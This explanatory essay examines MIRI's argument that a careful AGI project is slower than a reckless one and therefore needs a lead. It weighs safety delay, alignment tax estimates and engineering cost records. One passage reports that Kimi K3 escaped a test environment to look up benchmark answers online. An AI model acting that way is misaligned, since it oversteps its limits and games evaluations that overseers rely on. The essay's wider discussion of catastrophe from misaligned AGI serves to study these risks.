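# The argument that a safe AGI project must be slower and therefore needs a lead

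## What does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build one. Some researchers who study the risks think it will take much longer to build an AGI that reliably does what its makers intend than to build one that is merely powerful. If they are right, competition between developers is dangerous because a developer who spends two extra years on safety gives every less careful rival two more years to finish first. A safe AGI project can therefore succeed only if it already has a large lead.

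The argument comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well for the world. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of the texts that state it, and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director in 2017, shares the view. Its best-known critic within AI safety is Paul Christiano. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), and later founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano agrees with MIRI that AGI could end in catastrophe, but he expects safety to add much less time to a project.

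### Alignment and its price

A system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend, including in situations that they could not test. In the MIRI talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares illustrated misalignment with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water until the room floods. The broom carries water well, but its task differs slightly from what Mickey wanted, so making it stronger or faster would only flood the room sooner.

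The word "tries" is important in the definition because an aligned system can still make mistakes. Commenting on *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah separated a system's motivation from its competence. He hoped that an aligned system would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make its mistakes easier to survive.

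The alignment tax is the extra time or money an aligned system requires, and any loss of performance or design freedom, compared with an unaligned one. If the aligned version of a product needs 10% more computing power and reaches the market a month later, the extra computing power and the delay are both part of the tax. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to skip alignment, to so high that aligning the system makes it useless. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two responses for the cases in between, which are to get developers to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it.

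Christiano has spent most of his career trying to lower the alignment tax. The low-tax thesis is the view that research can make this tax small enough for careful developers to stay competitive. It usually goes together with prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. MIRI's argument is mainly about one part of the tax, the safety delay, which is the extra calendar time that a careful project needs compared with one that cuts corners.

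### How the argument took shape

Yudkowsky published an early version of the argument on 12 June 2013, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, roughly what researchers now call aligned AI. He pictured the future as a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI. Friendly AI, he thought, would take more mathematics and insight, and so more serial time, which extra workers cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. Unfriendly AI could be cobbled together from many separate pieces, which a large workforce can build in parallel. He drew the odd conclusion that slower economic growth might be good news, since it would put off the deadline for Friendly AI, though he did not recommend trying to slow the economy. The 2013 version already includes the race and the slower safe project, but its remedy is more time before anyone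 finishes, and it does not mention a head start for one project.

The head start became central to the argument in 2017. In an essay on 22 February, Yudkowsky estimated that an aligned AGI would take at least 50% longer to develop than an unaligned one, or two years longer if that is less. In a fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2017) described how things could go well, reasoning backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need to end the period of acute risk. That would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it soon enough was an aligned AGI with only the capabilities needed for the job. A project with a large enough technological lead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety would build that AGI.

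MIRI said that, besides speed, the project would need people with a security mindset, the habit of designing a system so that its safety depends on a small number of explicit, checkable assumptions. The project would also need closure, the ability to keep its code and key ideas within a trusted group. MIRI knew of no project that met all its conditions. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* later explained that most of this described what humanity probably has to do, not an organizational plan for MIRI.

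A franker document from the same months, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), stayed private until MIRI released it on 30 May 2022. Yudkowsky wrote it in answer to an AI researcher who had asked him in November 2017 what a good AGI project would look like. He asked for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors and rated two years as adequate. He wrote that unless some project has a reasonable lead, the tradeoffs between alignment and capability make the challenge "unwinnable". Less than a week after the release, his *AGI Ruin* (2022) restated the wider case in its bleakest form.

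### The premises

The argument compares two AGI projects with the same ideas and computing power. One accepts delay for the sake of safety, and the other cuts corners.

1. **No free alignment.** Making an AI system more capable does not by itself make it aligned.
2. **Delay.** Aligning an AGI takes substantial extra calendar time.
3. **Rivalry.** A rival can finish an unaligned AGI within that extra time, and will not wait.
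4. **Catastrophe.** The rival's unaligned AGI would be catastrophic.
5. **Conclusion.** So a careful project needs a lead.

The premise that alignment takes extra work rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. For example, a chess program does not become kinder as it gets better at chess. On this view, a developer who wants a system to have good goals has to work on that separately from making it more intelligent.

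Yudkowsky expects a careful AGI project to be slower because nobody yet knows which simple ideas for alignment work, and the project would have to find out for itself. He does not think alignment is slow by nature. He guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) in six months. He also does not demand perfect safety. In *AGI Ruin*, he would settle for a powerful AGI that carries out its task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

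A safety-minded company might well overtake a careless one because it has more chips or better researchers. This would not refute the delay premise, which compares companies with equal ideas and computing power. The same company could presumably have gone even faster without its precautions.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supports the rivalry premise by predicting that two years after the leading developer has an AI able to destroy the world, five others will have one too. His reason is that the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He gives no calculation for either figure, and both are best taken as an experienced guess. It is easier to accept that rivals will catch up than that they will do it this quickly, because as methods spread and hardware gets cheaper, less well-funded groups can do what once took a giant company.

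The catastrophe premise depends on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge falls, they find out why and build the next one differently. Past some level of capability, he argues, an unaligned AI kills everyone, so nobody is left to learn from the mistake. This also supports the delay premise, because a careful project cannot save time by building the dangerous system and seeing what goes wrong. It must do more of its checking in advance.

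How quickly the danger arrives depends partly on takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. If takeoff is sudden, a rival who finishes first might become unstoppable within days or weeks. If it is gradual, a head start of a few months would matter much less, because the rival's system would enter a world that already contains many nearly equal systems, some of them perhaps aligned and able to help contain it.

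### Counting the months

Finishing first is not enough for the careful project. Its rivals do not vanish when it succeeds, and a corner-cutter who finishes a year later can still cause the catastrophe. Yudkowsky therefore holds that the careful project must use its AGI for a pivotal act, something that stops anyone else from causing a catastrophe with a later system. That takes time too. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI writes the conclusion as a formula, but the premises and this addition come to a simple inequality:

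**lead ≥ safety delay + time needed to use the aligned system to remove the danger**

The lead here is the time between one project reaching a level of capability and its nearest rival reaching it. Here it runs from the month when the careful project could have finished an AGI by cutting every corner to the month when the rival reaches the same point. In that time, the careful project has to get through its safety delay, finish the AGI and put it to use. The lead must therefore be longer than the safety delay and the time needed to use the AGI added together.

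Suppose a careful project has a 12-month lead over its rival, but safety work delays it by 24 months and it then needs 6 months to use its AGI to remove the danger. It would have an aligned AGI in month 24 and remove the danger by month 30, but the rival finishes in month 12. The careful project would be 18 months too late, and would have needed a 30-month lead.

If the safety delay is 3 months instead, and the project's lead and the rival's speed stay the same, the careful project finishes in month 3 and has removed the danger by month 9, with 3 months to spare. The outcome changes only because alignment takes less time, which is why so much of the disagreement is about how long alignment takes.

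Even with no delay, the project in this example would still need a lead of 6 months. So someone who rejects the need for a lead because they think alignment takes little extra time must also believe that no single project has to use its AGI to stop the others, perhaps because quick alignment methods would spread and rivals would adopt them too.

Work that people finish before the clock starts also adds nothing to the delay. MIRI relied on this in 2017. It expected that most kinds of AGI could not be aligned after the fact "without long, multi-year delays", and its research aimed to steer developers early toward designs that would be easier to understand and align. MIRI also wanted to shrink the delay, but it doubted that anyone could do so for whatever design happened to arrive first.

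### Who disputes which premise

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all the premises. The people who reject the argument most completely deny that alignment takes extra work. If intelligence brings good values with it, a project has no reason to delay. In his 2017 document, Yudkowsky wrote that Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, expected AGI to be friendly automatically. Christiano does not share this belief. He thinks that if developers train a powerful system simply to maximize some measurable reward, they have no ready way to make it do what they want.

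Christiano also grants much of the rivalry premise. He agrees that whoever accepts the most risk can build the most efficient systems, and that a cautious country or company may fall behind. People who hope for treaties or joint slowdowns question a different part of the premise, that the rival will not wait. Yudkowsky answered in 2022 that restraint by the big developers delays the deadline but does not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. MIRI has itself moved toward restraint since then. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* described a pivot to policy and outreach, and reasoned that if alignment work cannot go faster, capabilities work has to go slower. One can also accept that a careful project needs a lead long enough to cover its extra time, and conclude that no such project will have one.

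The two camps' views on catastrophe are closer than they may look. Christiano takes the danger of unaligned AI seriously, but he has long expected a gradual takeoff, so he puts less weight on the moment when one project reaches AGI.

The two sides disagree most about the delay. Christiano hopes researchers can work out, in advance, alignment methods for present-day machine learning that add so little overhead that careful developers keep pace. He also seems to reject the older claim about serial time, that safety research divides less well among workers than other AI research. One answer to the online question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* points to an interview in which he appears to disagree with it. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists many remaining disagreements between him and MIRI and describes them as messy and not yet precise.

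Christiano and MIRI agree that developers could not safely compete if alignment caused a long delay. In that case, Christiano would look to coordination among developers rather than a head start for one of them. His optimism depends on the delay being short, whereas MIRI argues for a long lead on the assumption that it would be long.

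## Why would a careful project take at least half as long again?

Yudkowsky published his estimate of the safety delay in February 2017 in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He worded the estimate as a proposition that readers could vote on. He wrote it for people who agreed with him that intelligence does not bring good goals with it, but who doubted that alignment would add much development time.

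### The proposition

The two projects have the same ideas and similar computing power. The responsible one builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that in the ordinary case the responsible project will need at least 50% more serial time, or two more years, whichever is less.

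The two limits meet when the reckless project takes four years, since half of four is two. For anything longer, the two-year cap applies.

| Reckless project | 50% of that time | Minimum safety delay | Careful project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 12 years |

The two-year cap makes the claim fairly modest for long projects. A careful project that takes 12 years against its rival's 10 is only 20% slower. The minimum delay also depends on when the project is considered to have started, which Yudkowsky does not specify. Suppose a company has worked on AI for nine years and could reach AGI in one more year of reckless work. Its minimum safety delay is six months if only the last year counts, but two years if all ten do.

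The 25% threshold is low enough that a project with a 70% chance of failing would still qualify as responsible. The extra time in the proposition therefore gives a project a reasonable chance of success, but nothing close to a guarantee.

### The comparison with other engineering

Yudkowsky argues mainly from the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects usually turn out. As far as he knows, engineers normally need at least 50% more time when a system has to meet a strong demand of any one of these kinds:

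- It must be safe in some respect.
- It must work the first time in new conditions that nobody can test in advance.
- It must withstand strong forces.
- It must reliably avoid a single catastrophic failure.
- It must hold up under strong optimization pressure, as when attackers search for the one input that breaks a program.
- It must match complicated details of what its user wants.

An aligned AGI would probably have to meet all six.

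Yudkowsky takes his examples from many fields. Engineers cannot repair a space probe after launch, so they check and test it far more beforehand. A rocket must survive forces that a simple airplane never meets, and Yudkowsky thinks most of its cost goes into keeping it from exploding. He writes that NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep it small so that they can review all of it. He also guesses that surgeons need at least 50% longer to operate on a person than they would for an equally complex operation on a large plant, if killing one plant in ten were acceptable.

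A careful project takes longer because the team builds extra parts, enforces some properties everywhere in the system, tests for longer, and needs more people to approve each change. Sometimes it has to turn down a quick solution that a careless team would use. Nobody knows beforehand which part will fail, so the team must strengthen many parts that would have held anyway. Yudkowsky adds a list of precautions specific to AGI, but he thinks anyone with a concrete alignment plan would have a list of this kind.

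He also suspects that people who expect a short delay are underestimating the work, as planners usually do. He doubts a project manager would believe that a mission-critical feature touching every part of a program could take just 10% more time than leaving it out and cutting all the corners. AI researchers have a poor record of estimating how long work will take. They once gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project, and it turned out to need decades.

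Yudkowsky supports this with an experiment he cites from memory, in which students' "best case" and "average case" forecasts were the same and the actual results were slightly worse than their worst case. In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1994, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, or 27 if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as badly as possible. They actually took 55 or 56 days. Large organizations can underestimate by much more. NASA first expected the space shuttle's software to cost $20 million and spent about $200 million.

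But this optimism affects reckless projects too. If both projects take 64% longer than planned, as the students did, the careful one is still slower by the same percentage, although the gap in months grows. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's figure only if people underestimate safety work more than other work. That seems plausible for alignment, where much of the work is on problems nobody has encountered yet, but we can't learn whether it's true from a study of student theses.

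### What extra care has cost

Yudkowsky gives no measurements for most of his examples. The shuttle software is one of the few with good records. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman, 1996) describes the 260 people who maintained its 420,000 lines of code. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, whereas Fishman would expect about 5,000 in a commercial program of similar complexity. When the team changed 6,366 lines so that the shuttle could navigate by satellite, the specifications for that change were 2,500 pages long.

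Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for embedded systems engineers, puts the shuttle code at $1,000 a line and ordinary embedded software at $20 to $40. The shuttle code was therefore 25 to 50 times as expensive, somewhat less than Yudkowsky's 100. If the $1,000 is in the dollars of the time, adjusting for inflation would bring the ratio much closer to his. Some individual precautions were cheap, though. According to the National Academies, NASA paid $3.2 million a year for independent checks of the flight software, out of about $100 million for all the software's development and assurance.

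Cost per line is a poor measure of how long a project takes. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a gap of six to nine months between the delivery of each new version to NASA and its first flight. NASA used those months to test the complete system and train the crew. A reckless agency could have skipped much of that work. Nobody knows how much faster a reckless team would have delivered the software, but it would hardly have been 25 times faster.

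The records are even better for seL4, which is not on Yudkowsky's list. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that everything else depends on, and its makers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to build and the proof took 20.5, so the verified kernel took about ten times as much work as the kernel alone. Nine of the proof's person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team expected a similar kernel to take 8 person-years, including the proof, which is twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel without one.

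*Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (microkerneldude, 2016), written by a member of the seL4 team, compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier kernel without a correctness proof. Excluding one-off tools, seL4 cost two to three times as much per line. He expected the difference to disappear within a few years as computers generated more of the proof.

The kernel's design and proof took from April 2005 to July 2009. Two programmers could have done the 2.2 person-years of work for an unverified kernel in a little over a year, so verification probably delayed the first kernel by years, which is well over 50%. A second team could go much faster because the first had already worked out how to do it. Yudkowsky similarly says that people with a textbook from the future could solve alignment in months. His estimate of at least 50% more time is for people without that textbook,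 who have to work out the methods themselves.

Software managers often estimate effort and time with a model called COCOMO II, which multiplies the expected effort by a factor for how reliable the program has to be. In the table that *Model Driven Web Application Development With Agile Practices* (2016) reproduces, the factor runs from 0.82 for the lowest requirement to 1.26 for the highest, an increase of 54%. Rose-Hulman's example of the highest requirement is software that puts human life at risk. In an older version of the model, tabulated in *Software Effort Estimation using Radial Basis and Generalized Regression Neural Networks* (2010), the increase is 87%. The lower figure is close to the one recorded on LOCK, a secure computer system built under a US government contract, where formal assurance added about 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software.

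The manual for the model by USC (1997), the University of Southern California, also has a formula for the schedule. With effort in person-months and time in months, its simplest form is:

**time = 2.66 × effort^0.33**

A project's length grows much more slowly than the effort it takes, because managers put more people on bigger projects. With 54% more effort, the project takes only about 15% longer. Safety would have to multiply the effort by about 3.4 to make it take 50% longer. The repeat of seL4, at twice the ordinary effort, would take about 26% longer, while the original, at ten times the effort, would take more than twice as long.

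These records are stronger evidence for a large extra cost than for Yudkowsky's 50% extra time. They come closest to his figure where the work is new, as it was for seL4. The formula also assumes that a manager can speed up a project by hiring, which Yudkowsky doubts works for alignment.

### Could the careful project be faster?

A team that designs its system well and finds its mistakes early might finish before a team that rushes. Yudkowsky discussed this possibility in his November 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*.

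In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company that wants to send drones to poor countries to buy and sell goods. The head of the project, Mr. Topaz, worries that competitors will reach the market first and plans to think about security after he has a working prototype. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, whether a couple of extra weeks would be enough to make the drones secure. Coral tells her to expect two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls this "a very, very optimistic lower bound". In *Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (2025), an interview study of the German software industry, cost was the most frequent obstacle to building secure software, and it could lead firms to cut security work or postpone it, as Topaz does.

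Amber then asks whether good security practice could make a project so much cleaner that it beats its insecure competitors. Coral answers that a careless project with the same tools and insights can copy the careful one's method, leave out the checks, and go even faster.

Let *R* be the shortest time in which a project could build any AGI, and *C* the shortest time in which it could build an aligned one. Every plan that produces an aligned AGI also produces an AGI, so the safety delay, *C* − *R*, cannot be negative. If the fastest careful plan includes a step that serves only safety, a careless project can skip it and finish sooner.

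This happened in part with seL4. Its developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language that is easier to reason about, so that they could prove things about the design. Klein and colleagues found that writing the prototype first saved money, and they recommended it even for projects that didn't plan a proof. Such a project could use the faster method and skip the proof, which took 20 person-years.

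Amber also objects that careless engineers should be overwhelmed by their own bugs. Coral replies that they fix the bugs that show up in ordinary testing and then ship the product, leaving those that appear only in unusual conditions or when someone looks for them. The seL4 records support this. Student projects and work on a version for another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in the kernel before the proof of its C code began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144.

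Some evidence also suggests that carelessness costs more in the long run. John Munson, a computer scientist at the University of Idaho, told Fishman that 80% of the cost of modern software comes after the first version, because teams do not get it right the first time. But the savings from careful work would come too late to help a careful AGI project, because in Yudkowsky's scenario the rival needs to finish only one version.

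I find no gap in Coral's argument as a claim about the fastest possible plans, but it doesn't show how large the delay would be.

The figure of 50% depends on the comparisons with other engineering, because the argument that safety work adds time would hold equally well whether a two-year project included a week of it or a year. That argument also assumes that the careless project knows the careful one's methods, which would not be true if the careful project kept them secret. And if a safety technique is also what makes the system useful, leaving it out saves no time.

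### Do the comparisons fit AGI?

Yudkowsky chose his examples from memory, and nearly all come from fields where failure kills people or destroys something expensive. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of projects and measured what safety added to each. Some of his comparisons are impossible to check, such as the one between surgery on people and surgery on plants, because surgeons do not operate on plants. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, so we may learn little about them from the cost per line of code.

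Another objection is that some of these organizations are more careful than they need to be. Cook quotes the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who suspected that NASA might be better off with buggy software, and a NASA administrator who preferred to fly more missions and let some fail. A project that would accept any chance of success above 25% seems to need much less care than the shuttle did.

NASA can launch another probe after losing one, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody gets a second try with AGI. A 25% chance of overall success can also require very reliable behavior. Suppose an AGI makes a million independent decisions, and a mistake in any one of them would be catastrophic. To have a 25% chance of making no mistakes, its error rate must be below about one in 720,000. If only a handful of its decisions are that dangerous, the requirement is far easier to meet.

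People also disagree about whether the methods of high-reliability engineering would work for AGI. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers would achieve high reliability by adopting the safety practices of other engineering fields. A year later he called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out what an AI should do in each area and how much error is acceptable. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on the safety of critical systems, take a related approach in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), which draws on fields such as aircraft flight control to support AI companies' safety frameworks.

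The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes answered Achiam in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). From 2015 to 2021 Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions, understood why it should work, and compared their predictions with detailed tests.

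Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, no one could have specified how he should run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist yet. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem either. An AGI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes, and one that reliably obeys the spirit would need only a single line telling it not to do bad things.

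Yet Byrnes does not reject the engineers' standards. His colleagues' instrument worked on its first trip to the sun because they understood it so well, and he thinks AGI will need the same depth of understanding, though he does not know how to get it. A specification for AGI would presumably have to describe its motives instead of its individual actions.

Some readers were more hopeful. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots and extend them as the models improve. Another suggested making small components very reliable, such as by making a single model response resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. A third reader, who had worked on large cloud systems, warned that beyond about 99.9%, each further gain in reliability requires spending far more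 money and giving up far more features and speed than the last.

Yudkowsky's 50% figure does not account for this dispute, which affects the size of the delay. If Achiam is right, alignment is mostly laborious work of a familiar kind, and a developer can shorten it with money and staff. The delay could then be well below 50%, as the COCOMO formula suggests for ordinary safety-critical software. If Byrnes is right, a careful project must first discover how to understand its own system, and nobody can estimate how long that will take from the records of past rocket or kernel projects.

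## What would a careful project give up: time, performance or freedom of design?

Yudkowsky's 50% estimate covers only time. A careful project may also produce a system that costs more to run or performs worse, and it may have to do without methods that its rival uses freely. How much each of these disadvantages matters depends on how long the race is. A three-month delay can be enough to lose a short race, while in a long race a project can lose because its product is 10% too expensive.

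### What a lead can pay for

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three ways a safe AI system can lose to an unsafe one. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs about as little to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready at about the same time.

Kokotajlo first imagined a sudden takeoff that gives one project a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project whose system is twice as capable as its rival's and costs half as much still loses if the system takes 100 days longer to build. He then imagined a world economy that fills up with billions of AGI agents over several decades, while nobody holds most of the power. There, 100 days hardly matter, and the better and cheaper system wins. If a few powerful factions instead scheme against each other for almost a decade,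 he expected the one with the most capable AI advisers to win, even if those advisers are expensive.

In the slow economic contest, a careful developer could start two years ahead and still lose its customers because its system costs twice as much to run. Kokotajlo hoped for a race between two extremes. A race decided entirely by who finishes first would leave no time for alignment, while one in which timing didn't matter at all would give competition decades to favor systems that sacrifice something people value for a small gain in efficiency.

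*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes the same costs from inside a company. He defines the performance tax as whatever a model does worse after its developers align it. The development tax is what they spend on researchers, computing power and human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only been trained to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

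His rough guess was that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model OpenAI built it from. Most of that cost does not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of a larger model's budget.

Leike also suggested a way to put a number on lost performance, which is to count the extra computing power that an aligned model needs to catch up. A model can often do better by generating several answers and keeping the best. If it always needs two answers where the unaligned model needs one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. That is slightly too high, because the unaligned model would have generated one of those four answers anyway. The aligned model generates three extra answers on a tenth of its tasks, so the tax is 30%. If a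 model needs *n* answers on a share *p* of its tasks, then:

**performance tax = (*n* − 1) × *p***

This gives 100% for two answers every time, as Leike has it. His multiplication in the other case would have made that 200%.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and it was less widely adopted, although he pointed out that the products also differed in other ways. A company that uses AI for its own alignment research doesn't risk losing customers to such a tax. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to only 11%. Leike could therefore accept a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times for this work, provided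 it does not grow with every new generation of models.

The pivotal act that MIRI has in mind is similar, since an AGI that removes the danger does not have to win customers. But a performance tax can still slow the project. In the earlier example, the project needed 6 months to use its AGI. If it has a fixed number of chips and computing power limits its speed, a 30% tax stretches those 6 months to 7.8, and the project needs a longer lead. A development tax can have the same effect. If a project moves 20% of its chips from capabilities to safety, capabilities work that would have taken 12 months might take 15. A richer project could buy more chips instead, so the expense of safety becomes a delay mainly for projects that cannot get more of what they need.

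### A tax that rises and falls

The alignment tax may change a great deal as AI becomes more capable. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, asked how much safety work a dangerous technology needs at each stage of its development. Let *C* be everything that developers have invested in its capabilities so far, and *S*(*C*) the total investment in safety that would keep it safe at that stage, both in dollars or researcher-months. Then:

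**safety tax = *S*(*C*) / *C***

For some problems, engineers find a solution once and can reuse it at little cost, as with the codes that correct errors in noisy signals. *S* then stops growing, and the tax falls as spending on capabilities rises. If a solution costs $1 billion, the tax is 50% when developers have spent $2 billion on capabilities, but only 1% when they have spent $100 billion. In computer security, however, new software keeps creating openings for attackers, so defenders have to keep spending.

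Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on most dangerous technologies to peak partway through their development. A weak technology needs few precautions, and by the time it is mature, people know which precautions work. In between, developers must pay for precautions and for the research to find them. He thinks the height of the peak matters most. It should be fairly easy to get everyone to pay a tax that never exceeds 0.1%, but a tax of 1,000 times the spending on capabilities would take very serious coordination.

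A sudden peak is also harder to deal with than a gradual one. Cotton-Barratt writes that just after a large jump in capability, almost all further work might have to go into safety for a while. For a single project this amounts to a pause, so safety work that at first took a share of the budget then causes a safety delay.

The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. When engineers understand a danger well, a little more redundancy can make a system much safer. When they don't know how hard the problem is, which may be true of AI, a good chance of success could require a tax many times larger than a modest chance would. Yudkowsky's responsible project accepts a chance of success just above 25%, so its tax would be one of the lower ones.

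Cotton-Barratt guesses in *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) that the safety tax will peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. AIs that are about as good as people at research and planning would find it hard to build a power base or run a secret laboratory. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, moderately superintelligent systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align it. Between those two stages, AI might speed up capabilities research far more than safety research, because capabilities progress is easier to score.

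He says he is not very confident in this picture. Will Aldred, a commenter, gave superintelligence only a 30% or 40% chance of being good enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic philosophical mistake, unless its developers work hard on that skill. Cotton-Barratt answered that the tax can fall without AIs solving ethics, though they would need to reason well about factual questions that nobody can test yet, such as whether a planned system would do something its makers would consider terrible.

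If he is right, a careful project needs its lead when the alignment tax peaks, and spending a year perfecting earlier, safer systems may leave it with a year less at that point. A pivotal act would probably require an AI in roughly the range he describes, so MIRI's project might have to align its AGI when the tax is highest.

A project might also reduce its safety tax by applying the most expensive safety measures to only some of its AI's work. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposed reserving very expensive and very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If a developer spends 100 times as much on 0.1% of its tasks, its total costs rise by about 10%. The share has to be very small, because doing the same for 1% of tasks would roughly double the total.

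Some of these tasks are easy to name, such as developing the next frontier model. Gooen also suggests arranging work so that dangerous powers stay in a few places, much as companies give only a few trusted employees direct access to the bank account. One reader asked what the top 1% was a percentage of, and noted that companies already screen every request for dangerous uses. The reply was that those screens mostly block requests for things like bomb instructions, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work where a mistake would be terrible, such as changing a database for a nuclear weapons program.

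The proposal works best if the danger comes from the task, but a misaligned AI could do harm during a task that nobody thought risky. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Few people would have ranked taking a benchmark test among the riskiest 0.1% of tasks.

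### Building a smaller AGI

Leike starts counting time when the pretrained model is finished. Many of the precautions that Yudkowsky and MIRI wanted would come earlier, while the developers are still deciding what to build. A project that rejects a powerful method because nobody understands it has paid a price, but no test of the finished system would reveal how much. These are the main restrictions from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay and MIRI's strategy of the same year:

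| Restriction | What the project gives up |
|---|---|
| Build an AGI with only the abilities its task requires | Performance on everything else, in return for a shorter safety delay |
| Let the AGI improve only small parts of itself that nobody needs to understand fully | Time, because programmers must do work that a rival's AGI would do for itself |
| Keep large, opaque neural networks out of the parts that people must be able to trust | Freedom of design, and performance if the transparent substitute is worse |
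| Train a separate AI on different data to inspect the first | Money for development, and computing power for as long as both run |
| Have people approve every major action | Speed, whenever the AGI has to wait for them |
| Stop after any surprise and find the cause before going on | Time, in amounts that nobody can predict |
| Choose an approach to AGI early that will be easy to align | Freedom of design now, to avoid a delay of years later |

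MIRI meant the first restriction to make alignment quicker. It expected each additional ability to make an AGI substantially harder to align, so it wanted a "minimal aligned AGI" that could do a small set of science and engineering tasks and little else. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI warned against misreading this as "minimally aligned", since the developers should over-engineer the system for safety as well as leave out every ability they can.

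In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether a limited task is easier. People around MIRI often use the example of an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. Kosoy objected that "undesirable side effects" is a very complex concept. She argued that the concept of what an agent wants might have a fairly short mathematical description, so it could be easier to build an AI that works out what people want and does it.

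Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows such a description for human beings. Developers would have to extract people's preferences from situations that people can judge, then rely on them in situations that only a far more intelligent system can reach. Those people can also be fooled. He considers this much harder than training an AI to accept correction. But if Kosoy is right, a project that builds a minimal AGI gives up performance without saving time.

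Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a small test of how well developers can leave an ability out. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, but did not want to make the most dangerous hacking skills freely available. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated environments in which the model practices, but kept general coding skills.

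Moonshot then compared models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. So the cuts removed about a tenth of the model's successes, while the rest of its training more than doubled the older model's score. A developer who wants a minimal AGI could have the same problem, because general skill can restore much of what the developer left out. The cuts also did little to keep hacking skills from the public, since Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test.

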